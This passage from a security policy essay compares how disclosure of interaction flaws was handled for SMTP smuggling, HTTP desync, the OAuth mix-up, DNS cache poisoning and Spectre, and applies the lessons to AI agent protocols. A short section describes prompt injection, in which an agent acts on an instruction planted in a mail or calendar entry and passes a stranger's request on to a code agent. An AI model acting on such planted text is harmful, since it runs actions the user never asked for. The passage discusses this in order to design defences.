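CNAs will face the same trade-off with agent protocols. A single ID for MCP or A2A would spread a warning quickly, but deployers could not tell from it which products were vulnerable or already fixed. Separate IDs would show this, but only for products that somebody had examined, and they can hide a common cause. For instance, LiteLLM's record does not mention the MCP kit behind the dispute between OX Security and Anthropic.

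### A name does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw

The catalogue can give an interaction flaw an ID and a public record if someone persuades a vendor or a Root that it is a vulnerability, but it cannot make anyone fix the flaw. Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, and no rule requires a vendor to write a fix. In the rules, "ownership" means control of the catalogue entry. If a vendor refuses to assign an ID to a public flaw, another CNA may take over the record, and that CNA may have no access to the product's code.

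An ID puts pressure on vendors because scanners keep reporting the flaw until somebody deals with it, and customers ask when it will be patched. But the pressure falls on the vendor of whichever product the record names, and another product may be easier to change. In 2007, the program's opinion was that Internet Explorer had mishandled the link, but Mozilla promised to change Firefox to keep the malicious data out.

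## What happened when e-mail, web and login systems had flaws of this kind?

Mail servers, web servers and login services from different vendors exchanged messages long before AI agents passed tasks to one another. In all three systems, researchers found attacks that worked because the receiving product interpreted a message differently from the sending product, or couldn't determine where it came from. As with AI vendors, nobody could order these vendors to act, but most did, some within hours and others only after years.

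### E-mail: where does a message end?

Mail servers send each other messages over SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The sending server marks the end of a message with a line that contains only a full stop. Each line should end with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed. Unix systems use the line feed alone, and some mail servers accept that too.

In SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023), the security researcher Timo Longin describes how to exploit this difference. Suppose an attacker has an ordinary account with provider A and writes to someone at company B:

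1. The message starts with harmless text and then has a full stop on its own line, but the line before it ends with a line feed alone.
2. Below the full stop, the attacker adds the commands that begin a new e-mail, and then a second message that appears to come from A's administrator.
3. A's server does not treat the irregular sequence as an ending, so it sends everything on as one message.
4. B's server does treat it as an ending. It closes the first message there and accepts the rest as a second one.

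The forged message comes from A's real servers, so it passes SPF, a check that compares the sending server's address with a list published by the domain's owner. Microsoft's servers send mail for millions of domains, and an attacker could impersonate any of those domains to a receiving server that made this mistake. Longin sent SEC Consult's personnel department a message that appeared to come from the chief executive's address.

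The vendors responded very differently:

| Vendor | Side of the exchange | Learned of the flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMX | Sending | 29 July 2023 | Fixed it by 10 August and paid a reward |
| Microsoft | Sending | 26 July 2023 | Rated it moderate; fixed it by 16 October |
| Cisco | Receiving | 27 July 2023 | Called it a feature and kept the default setting |
| Postfix | Receiving | 18 December 2023, from the published article | Released a first fix on 22 December |

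Microsoft gave the flaw a low priority because the attack works only if the recipient's server accepts a non-standard ending. This was true, but the receiving server's vendor could equally have said that the attack works only if the sender's server lets such an ending through.

Cisco's gateway filters mail before it reaches a company's own server. By default, it converts stray carriage returns and line feeds into proper line endings, which can turn harmless characters into an end-of-message marker. Customers can switch this off, so SEC Consult concedes that calling it a feature is partly accurate. SEC Consult changed the setting on its own gateway and urged other customers to do the same. About 40,000 domains used the cloud version, and those that had kept the default were exposed.

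Both sides had broken a written rule. One e-mail standard from 2008 forbids receiving servers from accepting the irregular ending, and another from the same year forbids stray carriage returns and line feeds in the body of a message. On paper, the flaw therefore fails the conformity condition, but the lenient reading had been common practice for decades. Venema's *SMTP Smuggling*, the Postfix project's account, traces the practice to Sendmail, an early mail server that accepted lines ending in a line feed alone. Postfix, Exim and others did the same to stay compatible with programs written for Sendmail.

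### Why Postfix heard last

Postfix is one of the most widely used mail servers. SEC Consult's article lists Postfix and Sendmail as vulnerable in their default configurations, yet Venema learned this only when the article appeared. Administrators were about to leave for Christmas, and many organisations ban system changes over the holidays. Venema writes that critical information never reached the Postfix maintainers, who would otherwise have persuaded SEC Consult to wait.

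SEC Consult says it asked CERT/CC for help in August, partly to settle its argument with Cisco and partly to involve other vendors. Cisco repeated that the behaviour was a feature, and the other vendors did not respond on CERT/CC's online platform. SEC Consult took the lack of objections as a sign that the problem was smaller than it was, and now calls that a mistake. On 29 November CERT/CC agreed to publication because nobody had identified a software vulnerability. The discussion seems to have become a dispute about one product, when the participants needed a list of every server that accepted irregular endings.

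Vijay, a participant in the Postfix mailing list discussion, argued in *SMTP Smuggling disclosure process & VINCE* that SEC Consult should have taken the easy step of showing its draft article to all affected vendors, or that CERT/CC should have asked it to. Any Postfix maintainer who read the draft would have recognised the danger.

Postfix, Sendmail and Exim each received a separate CVE ID after publication. According to an early version of Venema's timeline, reproduced in Techrights' *SEC Consult is Irresponsible Publishes Attack Code for Postfix* (2023), someone outside SEC Consult created CVE-2023-51764 on 24 December and it contained "many factual errors".

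Testing tools soon caused another problem by reporting flaws that no one could exploit. Venema explains in *False vulnerability claims based on non-viable attack patterns* that some tools send a receiving server an odd message ending and report a vulnerability if the server accepts it. But an attacker must first get that ending through a real sending server, and no server will produce some of these endings. Testing only the receiving product therefore can't show whether the flaw is exploitable.

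### The web: how long is a request?

Many websites have a front server that receives visitors' requests and forwards them to a back server, which produces the pages. To save time, the front server sends many visitors' requests one after another over a single connection. The back server must find where each request ends, usually from a length stated at the start of the request.

In *HTTP Desync Attacks*, Kettle describes a request that states its length twice, first as six characters and then as five, and whose content is "12345G". The front server uses the first number and forwards all six characters. The back server uses the second, so it stops after "12345" and treats the "G" as the start of the next request. When the next visitor sends a request beginning with the command "POST", the back server reads "GPOST" and the visitor gets an error. An attacker can do more harm by leaving a longer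 fragment. On the project-management site Trello, Kettle left the beginning of a command that saved the next visitor's request, including the cookies that kept the visitor logged in, to Kettle's profile.

Linhart, Klein and colleagues, working with the security company Watchfire, first described HTTP request smuggling in *HTTP Request Smuggling* (2005). The attack exploits differences in how front and back servers read the same request. They listed about two dozen vulnerable pairs of servers and expected many more. One pair consisted of two SunONE products, so buying both servers from one maker did not guarantee protection. The makers of Squid, a front server, and of Check Point's firewall released fixes. The researchers wrote that the only complete solution was for every device to read requests in exactly the same strict way, which they didn't expect to happen soon.

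Klein (2020) recalls in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* that the subject then attracted little attention for almost a decade. James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger revived it in 2019. By then many servers rejected requests with two stated lengths, but attackers could create the same confusion another way. A request can also arrive in *chunks*, each with its own length, and a line at the top announces this. If an attacker slightly misspells or misplaces that line, one server may recognise it while the other uses the overall length. The altered line is harmless when both servers interpret it the same way.

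Kettle used the method to take over part of PayPal's login page and could have stolen the passwords of people using two particular browsers. PayPal's front servers belonged to Akamai, a *content delivery network*, which is a company that runs front servers for many other companies' sites. PayPal had Akamai's servers reject chunked requests and paid Kettle an $18,900 *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting a flaw. Weeks later Kettle got past the block by splitting the announcement over two lines, and PayPal paid another $20,000. The whole project earned more than $70,000.

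Vendors repaired their products separately. Kettle's *HTTP Desync Attacks: what happened next* reports that Akamai changed its servers within about 48 hours without telling the public. F5, which makes front servers, published workarounds, HAProxy released a new version, and the makers of the Go programming language published a CVE ID. Another popular front server was reportedly vulnerable only when paired with a back server called Gunicorn. Kettle suggested patching Gunicorn, though changing the front server might also have worked.

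### Twenty years of repairs

Kettle returned to the problem in *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025) and concluded that six years of repairs had mainly hidden it. Filters blocked the requests researchers used for testing, but the differences between servers remained. Kettle and several other researchers earned just over $350,000 by finding new variants.

One of them concerned Akamai again, and the team could report it either to Akamai or to each customer whose site it exposed. Kettle stepped back from that decision, and the others reported it to customers, collecting 74 bounties totalling $221,000. The flaw turned out to be entirely inside Akamai's systems, so the customers could do little except send Akamai support requests. Kettle then helped Akamai with the repair and received $9,000 from the company, but a full fix took another 65 days. Reporting to many customers paid far better than reporting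 to the one company that could fix the flaw, and it probably slowed the repair. By contrast, Cloudflare, another content delivery network, fixed a flaw affecting 24 million sites within hours of a direct report.

An interaction flaw in the narrower sense involved Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. AWS's front server fails to recognize certain malformed lines and passes them on, and Microsoft's web server, IIS, acts on them. AWS told Kettle that it knew about this but would not change it, because doing so would break some very old programs that send malformed requests. Customers who know about the flaw can fix it by changing two settings. As with Cisco's gateway, the vendor kept a risky default and left the deployer to deal with it.

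Kettle recommends that front and back servers stop using HTTP/1.1, the version of the web's protocol in which these attacks occur, to communicate with each other. HTTP/2 encodes the length of each message unambiguously, so a small programming error is much less likely to let an attacker interfere with other people's requests. But replacing HTTP/1.1 is slow, and when Kettle published, nginx, Akamai, Fastly and Amazon's CloudFront could not yet use HTTP/2 to connect to back servers. Some servers accept HTTP/2 from the visitor and translate it into HTTP/1.1 for the back server, which Kettle considers more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout.

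Replying on behalf of Squid in *What about http 1 must die?*, Jeffries (2025) said that the attacks were largely theoretical and depended on badly designed software, and pointed out that products that follow the current rules avoid several of them. But companies paid for demonstrations on their own sites, so "theoretical" is hard to accept. The point about the rules is sounder, though it helps only if the products on both sides follow them, and a site's owner may control just one. Even Jeffries thought the time to stop sending HTTP/1.1 was fast approaching.

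### Logins: who sent the reply?

OAuth is the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". It lets a website (the *client*) use someone's account at another company (the *identity provider*) without learning the password. The client sends the user's browser to the provider, where the user logs in. The provider then sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code, and the client exchanges the code with the provider for access to the account.

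Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, tried to prove mathematically that this procedure was secure, and found four attacks in the process. One of them, the *mix-up attack*, exploits the fact that the reply carrying the code did not reliably identify the provider that issued it. In its simplest form:

1. The user chooses to log in through a provider that an attacker controls. The client makes a note of the choice.
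2. The attacker's provider sends the browser on to an honest provider, where the user has an account and logs in.
3. The honest provider issues a code and sends the browser back to the client.
4. The client consults its note and presents the code to the attacker's provider.
5. The attacker starts a new login at the client, submits the stolen code and enters the user's account.

An alert user might notice the wrong login page at the second step. In the stronger version, the user chooses the honest provider and sees only its login page, because an attacker on the same wireless network alters the user's first request.

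The client and the honest provider had both followed the standard and its security advice. The flaw was in the standard itself, which made it easier to decide where to report it. Fett and colleagues told the IETF's OAuth working group and the developers of two login programs on which they had confirmed the attack. The working group agreed that the standard needed changing and prepared a draft using the researchers' fix.

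The final version, *RFC 9207* by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, appeared in March 2022, six years after the research. It adds the provider's own name to the provider's reply. The client compares this with the name in its note and rejects the reply if they differ. Fett and colleagues had already proved that this stops the attack. A client that works with only one provider is not at risk, but a developer who tested it thoroughly could still create the flaw years later just by connecting a second provider.

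Both providers and clients have to adopt the fix, and the standard lets clients accept replies without a name from providers that do not support it. WorkOS, which sells login software, writes that four years later many OAuth libraries still did not check the name by default. The issuer check in MCP's July 2026 revision makes the same comparison.

A problem closely related to the mix-up has since appeared on *integration platforms*, services that connect a person's accounts so that, for example, a new entry in one application triggers an e-mail from another. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, studied workflow tools, virtual assistants and smart-home systems. Many of these platforms let outside developers publish applications in an open marketplace, so an attacker can act as the dishonest party by publishing one. *One Hack to Rule Them All* (2025), a summary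 of the team's earlier conference talk, reports successful attacks on 24 of 25 mainstream platforms, leading to account takeovers or leaks of private data. The platforms had not checked that a login belonged to both the right user and the right application.

Luo and colleagues worked with the vendors to fix the flaws. Two members of the team also helped write *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), a draft that would add newly discovered threats to the IETF's advice. *Back to the Future* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how old web attacks return when people let AI agents use their accounts through services that handle OAuth for many agents and tools.

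### Three ways to remove the ambiguity

The quickest fix is for one vendor to make its product strict. GMX did so in 12 days, and after that nobody could use its servers for the known attack, even against a lenient receiving server. A strict receiving server likewise protects its own users from every lenient sending server. No vendor has to wait for another, but the one that makes its product strict has to deal with rejected messages and annoyed customers.

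That drawback depends on where the change is made. In 2019 Kettle recommended making it in the front server, because the front server can rewrite an ambiguous request into a clear one, while the back server can only refuse it. In January 2024 Venema released a second, gentler fix for Postfix that still accepts irregular line endings inside a message but requires the proper marker at its end. But Postfix versions before 3.9 leave the protection off unless an administrator enables it.

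A second approach is to make every product read messages identically, as Linhart and colleagues wanted in 2005. This spreads the work among vendors, but one careless new vendor can bring the flaw back. Using a single vendor's products is only a partial substitute, since Kettle found a site behind two layers of Akamai servers and got the two layers to read a request differently.

The third approach is to change the standard so that only one reading is possible. HTTP/2 does this for lengths, and RFC 9207 does it for the sender of a login reply. E-mail's equivalent is an optional command, BDAT, which lets the sending server state a message's length in advance instead of marking its end. Microsoft's servers used BDAT whenever the receiving server supported it, and SEC Consult's attack failed in those cases. But about half of the Postfix servers that SEC Consult found on the internet did not offer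 BDAT, and Microsoft's servers used an end marker when sending to those.

An unambiguous format therefore gives full protection only when people stop using the old one. A written ban on the bad behaviour achieves even less, since the e-mail standard had forbidden the irregular ending for 15 years before Longin exploited it. One strict vendor can do more against a known attack in a few weeks than a protocol body can in several years. But a better format is the stronger defence against variants that nobody has found yet. HTTP/1.1 lacks such a format and has needed a long series of repairs.

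### Agents have no correct reading to enforce

In all these repairs, the engineers could define a right answer, such as which character ends a message, how long a request is, or which provider issued a login code. If two servers interpret the same data differently, somebody can check the standard to see which one is wrong, or change the standard if it doesn't cover the case.

Parts of an agent's traffic work this way too. For example, the tool names in an MCP request's header and message either match or don't. But no standard specifies what an agent should do with a calendar entry that contains a request to install a program. One model may treat the entry as an instruction and another as information, and the same model may handle it differently if the user words their prompt another way. A strict receiver cannot reject every ambiguous sentence without rejecting most ordinary language. The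 vendors also cannot agree on one strict way of reading, although web-server makers in principle could.

Getting both agents to interpret a task identically would not be enough to prevent these attacks. In the example of the mail agent and the code agent, both interpret the task as an instruction to run the script. The attack succeeds because B receives no indication that a stranger asked for it. This resembles the OAuth mix-up more than either kind of smuggling, and suggests a similar repair. A task sent over A2A could carry a field stating whether any outside text influenced it, and if so, B could ask a member of staff before acting. A standard could define the meaning of this field precisely, unlike that of the sentence in the mail.

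The field would be harder to fill in correctly than the provider's name in OAuth. An honest login provider can always supply its own name, but a language model cannot reliably identify which of the sentences it has read led it to request a task. Ordinary software around the model would have to set the field. The simplest way would be to mark every task as influenced from outside once the agent has read a stranger's mail. If the agent's job is reading mail, nearly every task would be marked, so the field would give B little information.

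## What did the DNS and Spectre disclosures show about rivals fixing a flaw together?

Most of the mail and web vendors repaired their products separately, and the Postfix project learned from a published article that its own product was vulnerable. In 2008 and 2017, competing companies tried to avoid that kind of surprise by preparing fixes in secret and releasing them together. The 2008 weakness was in DNS, a protocol that many products shared, and the 2017 weakness, Spectre, was in the design of processors, so neither was an interaction flaw. The two cases can't settle who owns a flaw between two products, but they show what happens when rivals have to keep the same secret and meet the same deadline.

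### How a forged reply wins a race

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. A computer usually sends its query to a *resolver*, a server at its internet provider or employer. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the server responsible for the domain, stores the reply for a set time and gives it to everyone else who looks up the same name. In *cache poisoning*, an attacker gets a false reply into that store, or cache, and can then send all those people to a fake bank site or intercept their e-mail.

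The resolver accepts the first reply that matches its question. The reply must appear to come from the right server, which attackers can fake, and it must repeat an identification number that the resolver picked at random. The number has 16 bits, so each forged reply has one chance in 65,536 of matching it. The attacker can send many forgeries, but only until the true reply arrives, perhaps a tenth of a second after the question. The resolver then stores the true reply, and the attacker has to wait for it to expire before trying again.

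In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attack, which MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes, goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker gets the resolver to look up a made-up name, such as 1.example.com. The resolver has no stored answer, so it sends a question to example.com's server.
2. The attacker sends a burst of forged replies, each with a different guess at the identification number.
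3. If one guess is right and arrives before the true reply, the resolver accepts it. The forgery also contains a false address for example.com's own server, and the resolver stores that too.
4. If every guess fails, the attacker starts again with 2.example.com.

Suppose an attacker sends 7,000 forged replies a second and each race lasts a tenth of a second. The attacker gets 700 guesses per race, so the chance of winning one is 700/65,536, or about 1.1%. That gives an even chance of winning at least once in 65 races, which take less than seven seconds. *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) also gives a figure of seven seconds. For an attacker who can race only once an hour, it gives about a week, though that figure also allows for having to guess which of a domain's servers will reply.

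The remedy was to make the attacker guess a second number. Every message leaves a computer through a numbered *port*, and the reply has to come back to the same one. Many resolvers sent all their questions from one port, so attackers knew which port to target. If the resolver instead picks one of about 64,000 ports at random for each question, a forgery has about one chance in 4.2 billion (65,536 × 64,000) of matching both numbers. At 7,000 forgeries a second, an attacker now needs about 116 hours for an even chance of success.

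CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) warned that random ports make the attack impractical but cannot completely prevent it. Full prevention requires changing the protocol, for example with DNSSEC, which adds cryptographic signatures to replies.

Both the weakness and the remedy were already known. The day after the joint release, Bellovin (2008) pointed out in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* that the DNS engineer Paul Vixie had described the basic attack in 1995. PowerDNS, one of the smaller DNS products, had used random ports since 2006. Most other vendors switched to random ports only when they faced a practical attack and a shared deadline.

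### Fourteen weeks of secrecy

Kaminsky took the problem to Vixie, then president of the Internet Systems Consortium, which made the most common DNS software. Vixie understood it in about 20 seconds, then asked Kaminsky never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. CERT/CC learned of the flaw on 19 March 2008. On 31 March, sixteen researchers met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, according to eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole*. Cisco, Microsoft and the US government took part, among others, and some people boarded planes without knowing what the flaw was.

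The group chose random ports partly because they make forged replies of every kind less likely to succeed, so a patch would not show attackers which trick had prompted it. The group also agreed that all the vendors would release their patches on the same day. Attackers often compare a program before and after a patch to find out what the patch repairs, so the first vendor to release would have endangered its rivals' customers.

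Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, describes how CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors in two rounds. The first message gave no details and only tried to find out who had written their own DNS software. The second contained the technical explanation and the timetable. CERT/CC recorded when it formally notified each vendor, although some, such as Microsoft, had known earlier:

| Vendor | Formal notice in 2008 | Repair |
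|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14 April | 8 July |
| Juniper | 21 April | In software built from 23 May |
| Internet Systems Consortium | 29 April | 8 July |
| OpenBSD | 5 May | 23 July for its stable versions |
| Apple | 5 May | 31 July |
| QNX | 5 May | In a later version, which QNX reported in June 2009 |
| PowerDNS | 13 May | None needed |
| djbdns | 10 July | None needed |

On 8 July, 99 days after the meeting, Kaminsky and more than 80 vendors announced the flaw and released patches. Nobody had leaked it. The list also shows how hard it is to reach everyone, since CERT/CC notified the makers of dnsmasq, a vulnerable product, only the day after the release. The vendors Force10 and NEC had believed their products were safe but later reported that some were vulnerable.

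### The leak and the patching

Kaminsky planned to give administrators about a month before explaining the flaw at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. (Faber's slides put the talk a day later.) He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then. Some resented this, and others suspected that he was advertising his talk. Administrators complained that they had to decide whether to change a critical system without knowing what the change was for.

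Kaminsky explained the flaw privately to two of the doubters, including Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security, and both changed their minds. On 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess at how the attack worked, and a detailed explanation soon appeared on Matasano's site. The company took it down, but copies had already spread. Working attack code was public two days later, and by 30 July CERT/CC had confirmation of real attacks. In one, somebody altered an AT&T server so that people trying to reach Google's home page saw a copy filled with advertisements.

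Secrecy was already failing before the leak. Claburn (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, reports that the researcher Pieter de Boer worked out the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. De Boer evidently kept quiet, because his discovery became public only in August.

Many servers were still unpatched when the flaw's details leaked and attack code came out. Faber checked whether servers in recorded network traffic still used a single port, which left them vulnerable. In one group, 62% were vulnerable at the start and 25% still were a month later. Of the servers used by visitors to a test page on Kaminsky's blog, 85% were vulnerable on 8 and 9 July, and just over half were on 25 July, two days after the attack code came out. These visitors had chosen to run the test, so their servers may not be typical.

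Faber concluded that the long private phase had added little risk and that 30 days between patch and explanation would have been enough. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a quarter of the measured servers were still open to attack after four weeks and Apple's patch came out 23 days after the joint release.

### Who heard about Spectre and Meltdown

A processor would often sit idle while waiting for data, so it predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early, which is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in a small, fast memory called a cache. An attacker can make the processor read a secret, such as one character of a password, during speculative execution and use it to choose which other piece of data to fetch. The attacker's program then times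 how long each possible piece takes to read. The fastest is the one already in the cache, which reveals the character. Repeating this yields the whole password. Meltdown and Spectre were the first attacks that worked this way.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, reported the attacks to the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017. University researchers and private companies had also found them independently. Also in June 2017, FIRST, an international association of security teams, published guidelines for disclosures that involve many vendors.

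Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days. Intel (2018) explained in a letter to members of Congress that Project Zero extended the period to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes. That was more than twice the usual time. Once the fixes were far enough along, Intel told certain computer makers and cloud providers about the flaw, on condition that they kept it confidential.

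Many others got no advance notice. Data Center Dynamics reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had months to protect their cloud services, while smaller competitors such as DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH learned of the flaws from the news. Several of the smaller firms then pooled their efforts. Volunteers who maintain operating systems were in an even weaker position, because they often have no business relationship with a chip maker that could get them early notice. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC, which had coordinated the DNS release, learned of the flaws on 3 January 2018, when they became public.

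The Spectre disclosure came six days before the planned date. Developers had been changing operating systems in ways that made sense only if something was seriously wrong with processors, and outsiders worked out why. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, dates the first public signs to November 2017. He thought a case of this size was unlikely to stay secret for long.

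### What the companies told Congress

In January 2018 a committee of the House of Representatives asked seven companies who had proposed the embargo and why government bodies had not heard sooner. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarises the replies. None of the seven had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before publication, and they said they had followed standard industry practice. Intel said the guidance it relied on included CERT/CC's own guide to disclosure, and mentioned its membership of ICASI, an industry security consortium.

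Intel argued that telling more people would not have produced fixes any faster but would have made a leak more likely. It had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It knew of no attacks, and it thought the danger to infrastructure such as power stations and hospitals was probably low, because an attacker first has to run a program on the target machine, which most industrial control computers do not allow.

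The argument works if early notice is only for writing the fix, but many organisations also have to test a fix before they can install it safely. Manion lists several faulty updates. An Intel update made some machines unstable, and a Windows update left some computers with AMD processors unable to start. Another Windows update, meant to stop programs from reading protected memory, mistakenly let any user read it and take over the computer. Manion attributes these faults partly to the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, to a lack of time. The fixes also slowed busy servers, so some operators may have had to buy more.

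The choice of whom to tell also raised political and commercial objections. Senators John Thune and Bill Nelson, writing for the Senate Commerce Committee (2018), cited a press report that a few Chinese customers had known about the flaws before the US government did. They asked whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws. Cloud companies that hear early can advertise that their customers are safe while rivals are still looking for a fix. A vendor that leads a disclosure can therefore affect competition among its customers, even if it decides whom to tell based only on who can help.

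Manion still called the process "reasonably successful", given that Intel, AMD and ARM had cooperated despite being competitors. But he thought they had worried too much about leaks, and he would have told more vendors and at least the US government. He also described an order of notification that would limit the risk. Vendors who can fix the source of the flaw would hear first, then those who build on their products, and then, in rare cases, the large operators whose services everyone else needs to get the patches.

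Telling governments is difficult, however, because they may be both customers and regulators, and a company has to trust them to use the information only for defence. A few days' notice may also be of little use. Microsoft had a programme that told qualified governments about flaws five days before publication. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days before the planned date, so that notice would have arrived a day after the disclosure.

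### Why these rivals had a reason to cooperate

Both the DNS and processor cases fail the removal condition. A resolver with a fixed port was open to forgery whatever other vendors' products it talked to, and the processors would have leaked data under any operating system that did not work around the problem. The DNS case does resemble an interaction flaw in one way: Kaminsky told reporters that DNS was "behaving exactly like it's supposed to behave", which is also how vendors describe their products in an interaction flaw. Repairing the processor flaws took two kinds of vendor, because most defences needed changes to both the chips' internal software and the operating system. Manion expected only redesigned chips to fully cure most of the flaws.

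When Microsoft patched its DNS software, it protected only its own customers, so Cisco could not rely on Microsoft's patch. In the mail example, however, a change to either agent protects the firm, so each vendor can hope that the other will make the change and lose the convenience. Vendors could copy the secrecy, the common date and the order of notification for agents, but only after somebody had persuaded them to take part.

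The DNS repair produced something close to an interaction flaw. Many organisations connect to the internet through a gateway that lets all their machines share one address. To keep track of their traffic, the gateway replaces the port number on each outgoing message, and some gateways used predictable numbers. A patched resolver sent its queries from random ports and was safe on its own. Behind one of these gateways it became vulnerable again, because the gateway, doing its ordinary job, replaced the random ports with guessable ones.

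Kaminsky said that 15% of the 500 largest US companies had tried to patch but had trouble with their gateways, and Faber put the share of affected machines at 5% to 10%. The agreement among the DNS vendors could not solve this problem. CERT/CC's public note warned administrators about it, but they still had to notice the combination of patch and gateway and then reconfigure or replace the gateway.

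### The arithmetic of an embargo

If vendors wait until everyone is ready, the slowest one determines the disclosure date. In 2008 Juniper was building repaired software by 23 May, 46 days before the announcement. Waiting for Apple would have delayed the announcement by another 23 days, and waiting for QNX might have delayed it by most of a year. The DNS group chose a fixed date instead, so customers of slow vendors had no fix when the flaw was announced.

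Suppose each vendor has a 90% chance of finishing within 90 days, and each party that knows the secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in that time. These rates are invented. The chance that all *n* vendors finish is 0.9^n. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the chance for each party, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The results are:

| Parties | All are ready in 90 days | At least one leaks |
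|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 10% |
| 30 | 4% | 45% |
| 150 | Almost never | 95% |

Adding parties therefore makes both a late vendor and a leak more likely, and a longer wait raises the chance of a leak further. If the embargo runs for another 90 days at the same leak rate, that chance rises from 10% to 18% for five parties and from 45% to 70% for thirty. This is why Manion advises shorter embargoes for disclosures with more participants.

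The formula assumes that the parties leak independently, but they may not. If two vendors use the same contractor or mailing list, one mistake can expose both, and the formula would overstate the chance of a leak by counting one risk twice. But a large group also gives each member more people to talk to, which could raise *p*.

The DNS case suggests that a *p* of 2% is too high for careful vendors. CERT/CC contacted about 150 of them, and the secret still lasted until the release. For a group of that size to have a 50% chance of keeping the secret, *p* would have to be about 0.5%. However, some of these vendors never received the details and others received them late, so the number of parties was effectively smaller. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.

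An interaction flaw may be easier to keep secret because it can involve very few vendors. If two vendors each have the same 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is only about 4%. This advantage disappears if the finder also has to warn every firm that has connected the two products. A vendor may not know who those firms are, and warning them all is nearly the same as publishing the flaw.

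### What faster discovery does to the wait

The formula leaves out people who were never told about the flaw but might find it themselves. De Boer worked out the DNS flaw alone. Several groups found the processor flaws independently, and outsiders inferred those flaws from half-finished patches. If *q* is the chance that some outsider finds the flaw during the embargo, the chance that the secret gets out becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. AI matters to embargoes mainly because it may raise *q*.

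There is some measured evidence from 2026 that AI can find serious weaknesses quickly. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system was at risk. De Boer's 51 hours is similar, but the tasks were very different because he knew that a flaw existed, knew which protocol it was in and could study the patches.

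The HAWK result measures discovery, not how long a model needs to turn a patch into a working attack, which matters more once the first vendor has released its fix. Anthropic had earlier reported that the same model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, so the ability exists. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. These companies are informed, but some also sell AI and security services, and their forecast gives no rate to put into the formula.

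Faster discovery by outsiders still clearly weakens Intel's argument for telling only those who could write the fix. At the same 2% rate per party, if outsiders have no chance of finding the flaw, telling thirty parties instead of five raises the risk of exposure from 10% to 45%, which is a strong reason to tell fewer parties. If outsiders have an 80% chance, the risk rises only from 82% to 89%. The secret will probably get out anyway, and the twenty-five extra parties, if told, would have time to prepare.

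The risk that outsiders will find a flaw favours shorter embargoes. If they have a 1% chance each day of finding it, they have a 26% chance of finding it within 30 days and a 63% chance within the 99 days that the DNS vendors took. AI may help vendors meet shorter deadlines by writing and testing patches. But installation was the slow part in 2008, and many organisations will still want people to check changes to critical systems before accepting them. If attackers can derive an attack from a patch within hours of its release, a vendor that releases its own patch three weeks late, as Apple did, will leave its customers exposed for nearly all of that time.

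### Two AI companies and a secret about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now used to secure the internet. Both companies made their discoveries while testing unreleased models. Every product that uses the affected methods shares the weaknesses, so these are not interaction flaws either. The newer US standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which organisations have already begun to adopt, are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics.

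The two rivals told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. In the processor case, by contrast, US-CERT learned of the flaws from the news. The rivals have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they urged everyone to switch to the post-quantum standards sooner.

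As in 2008, a warning without details caused trouble of its own. The government issued its call to replace existing cryptography on 2 December, three days before the companies explained their part in it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled financial markets. The DNS vendors could give administrators a patch on the day they issued their warning, but replacing cryptography throughout an organisation's systems usually takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027.

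This embargo also depends on outsiders not finding the same weaknesses. The statement does not make clear whether the two companies found the same ones, but if they did, each was an outsider that rediscovered the other's secret. They acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Even if both companies meet their deadline, the secret will have to last longer to protect organisations that switch later.

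## Who takes the report and runs the disclosure today?

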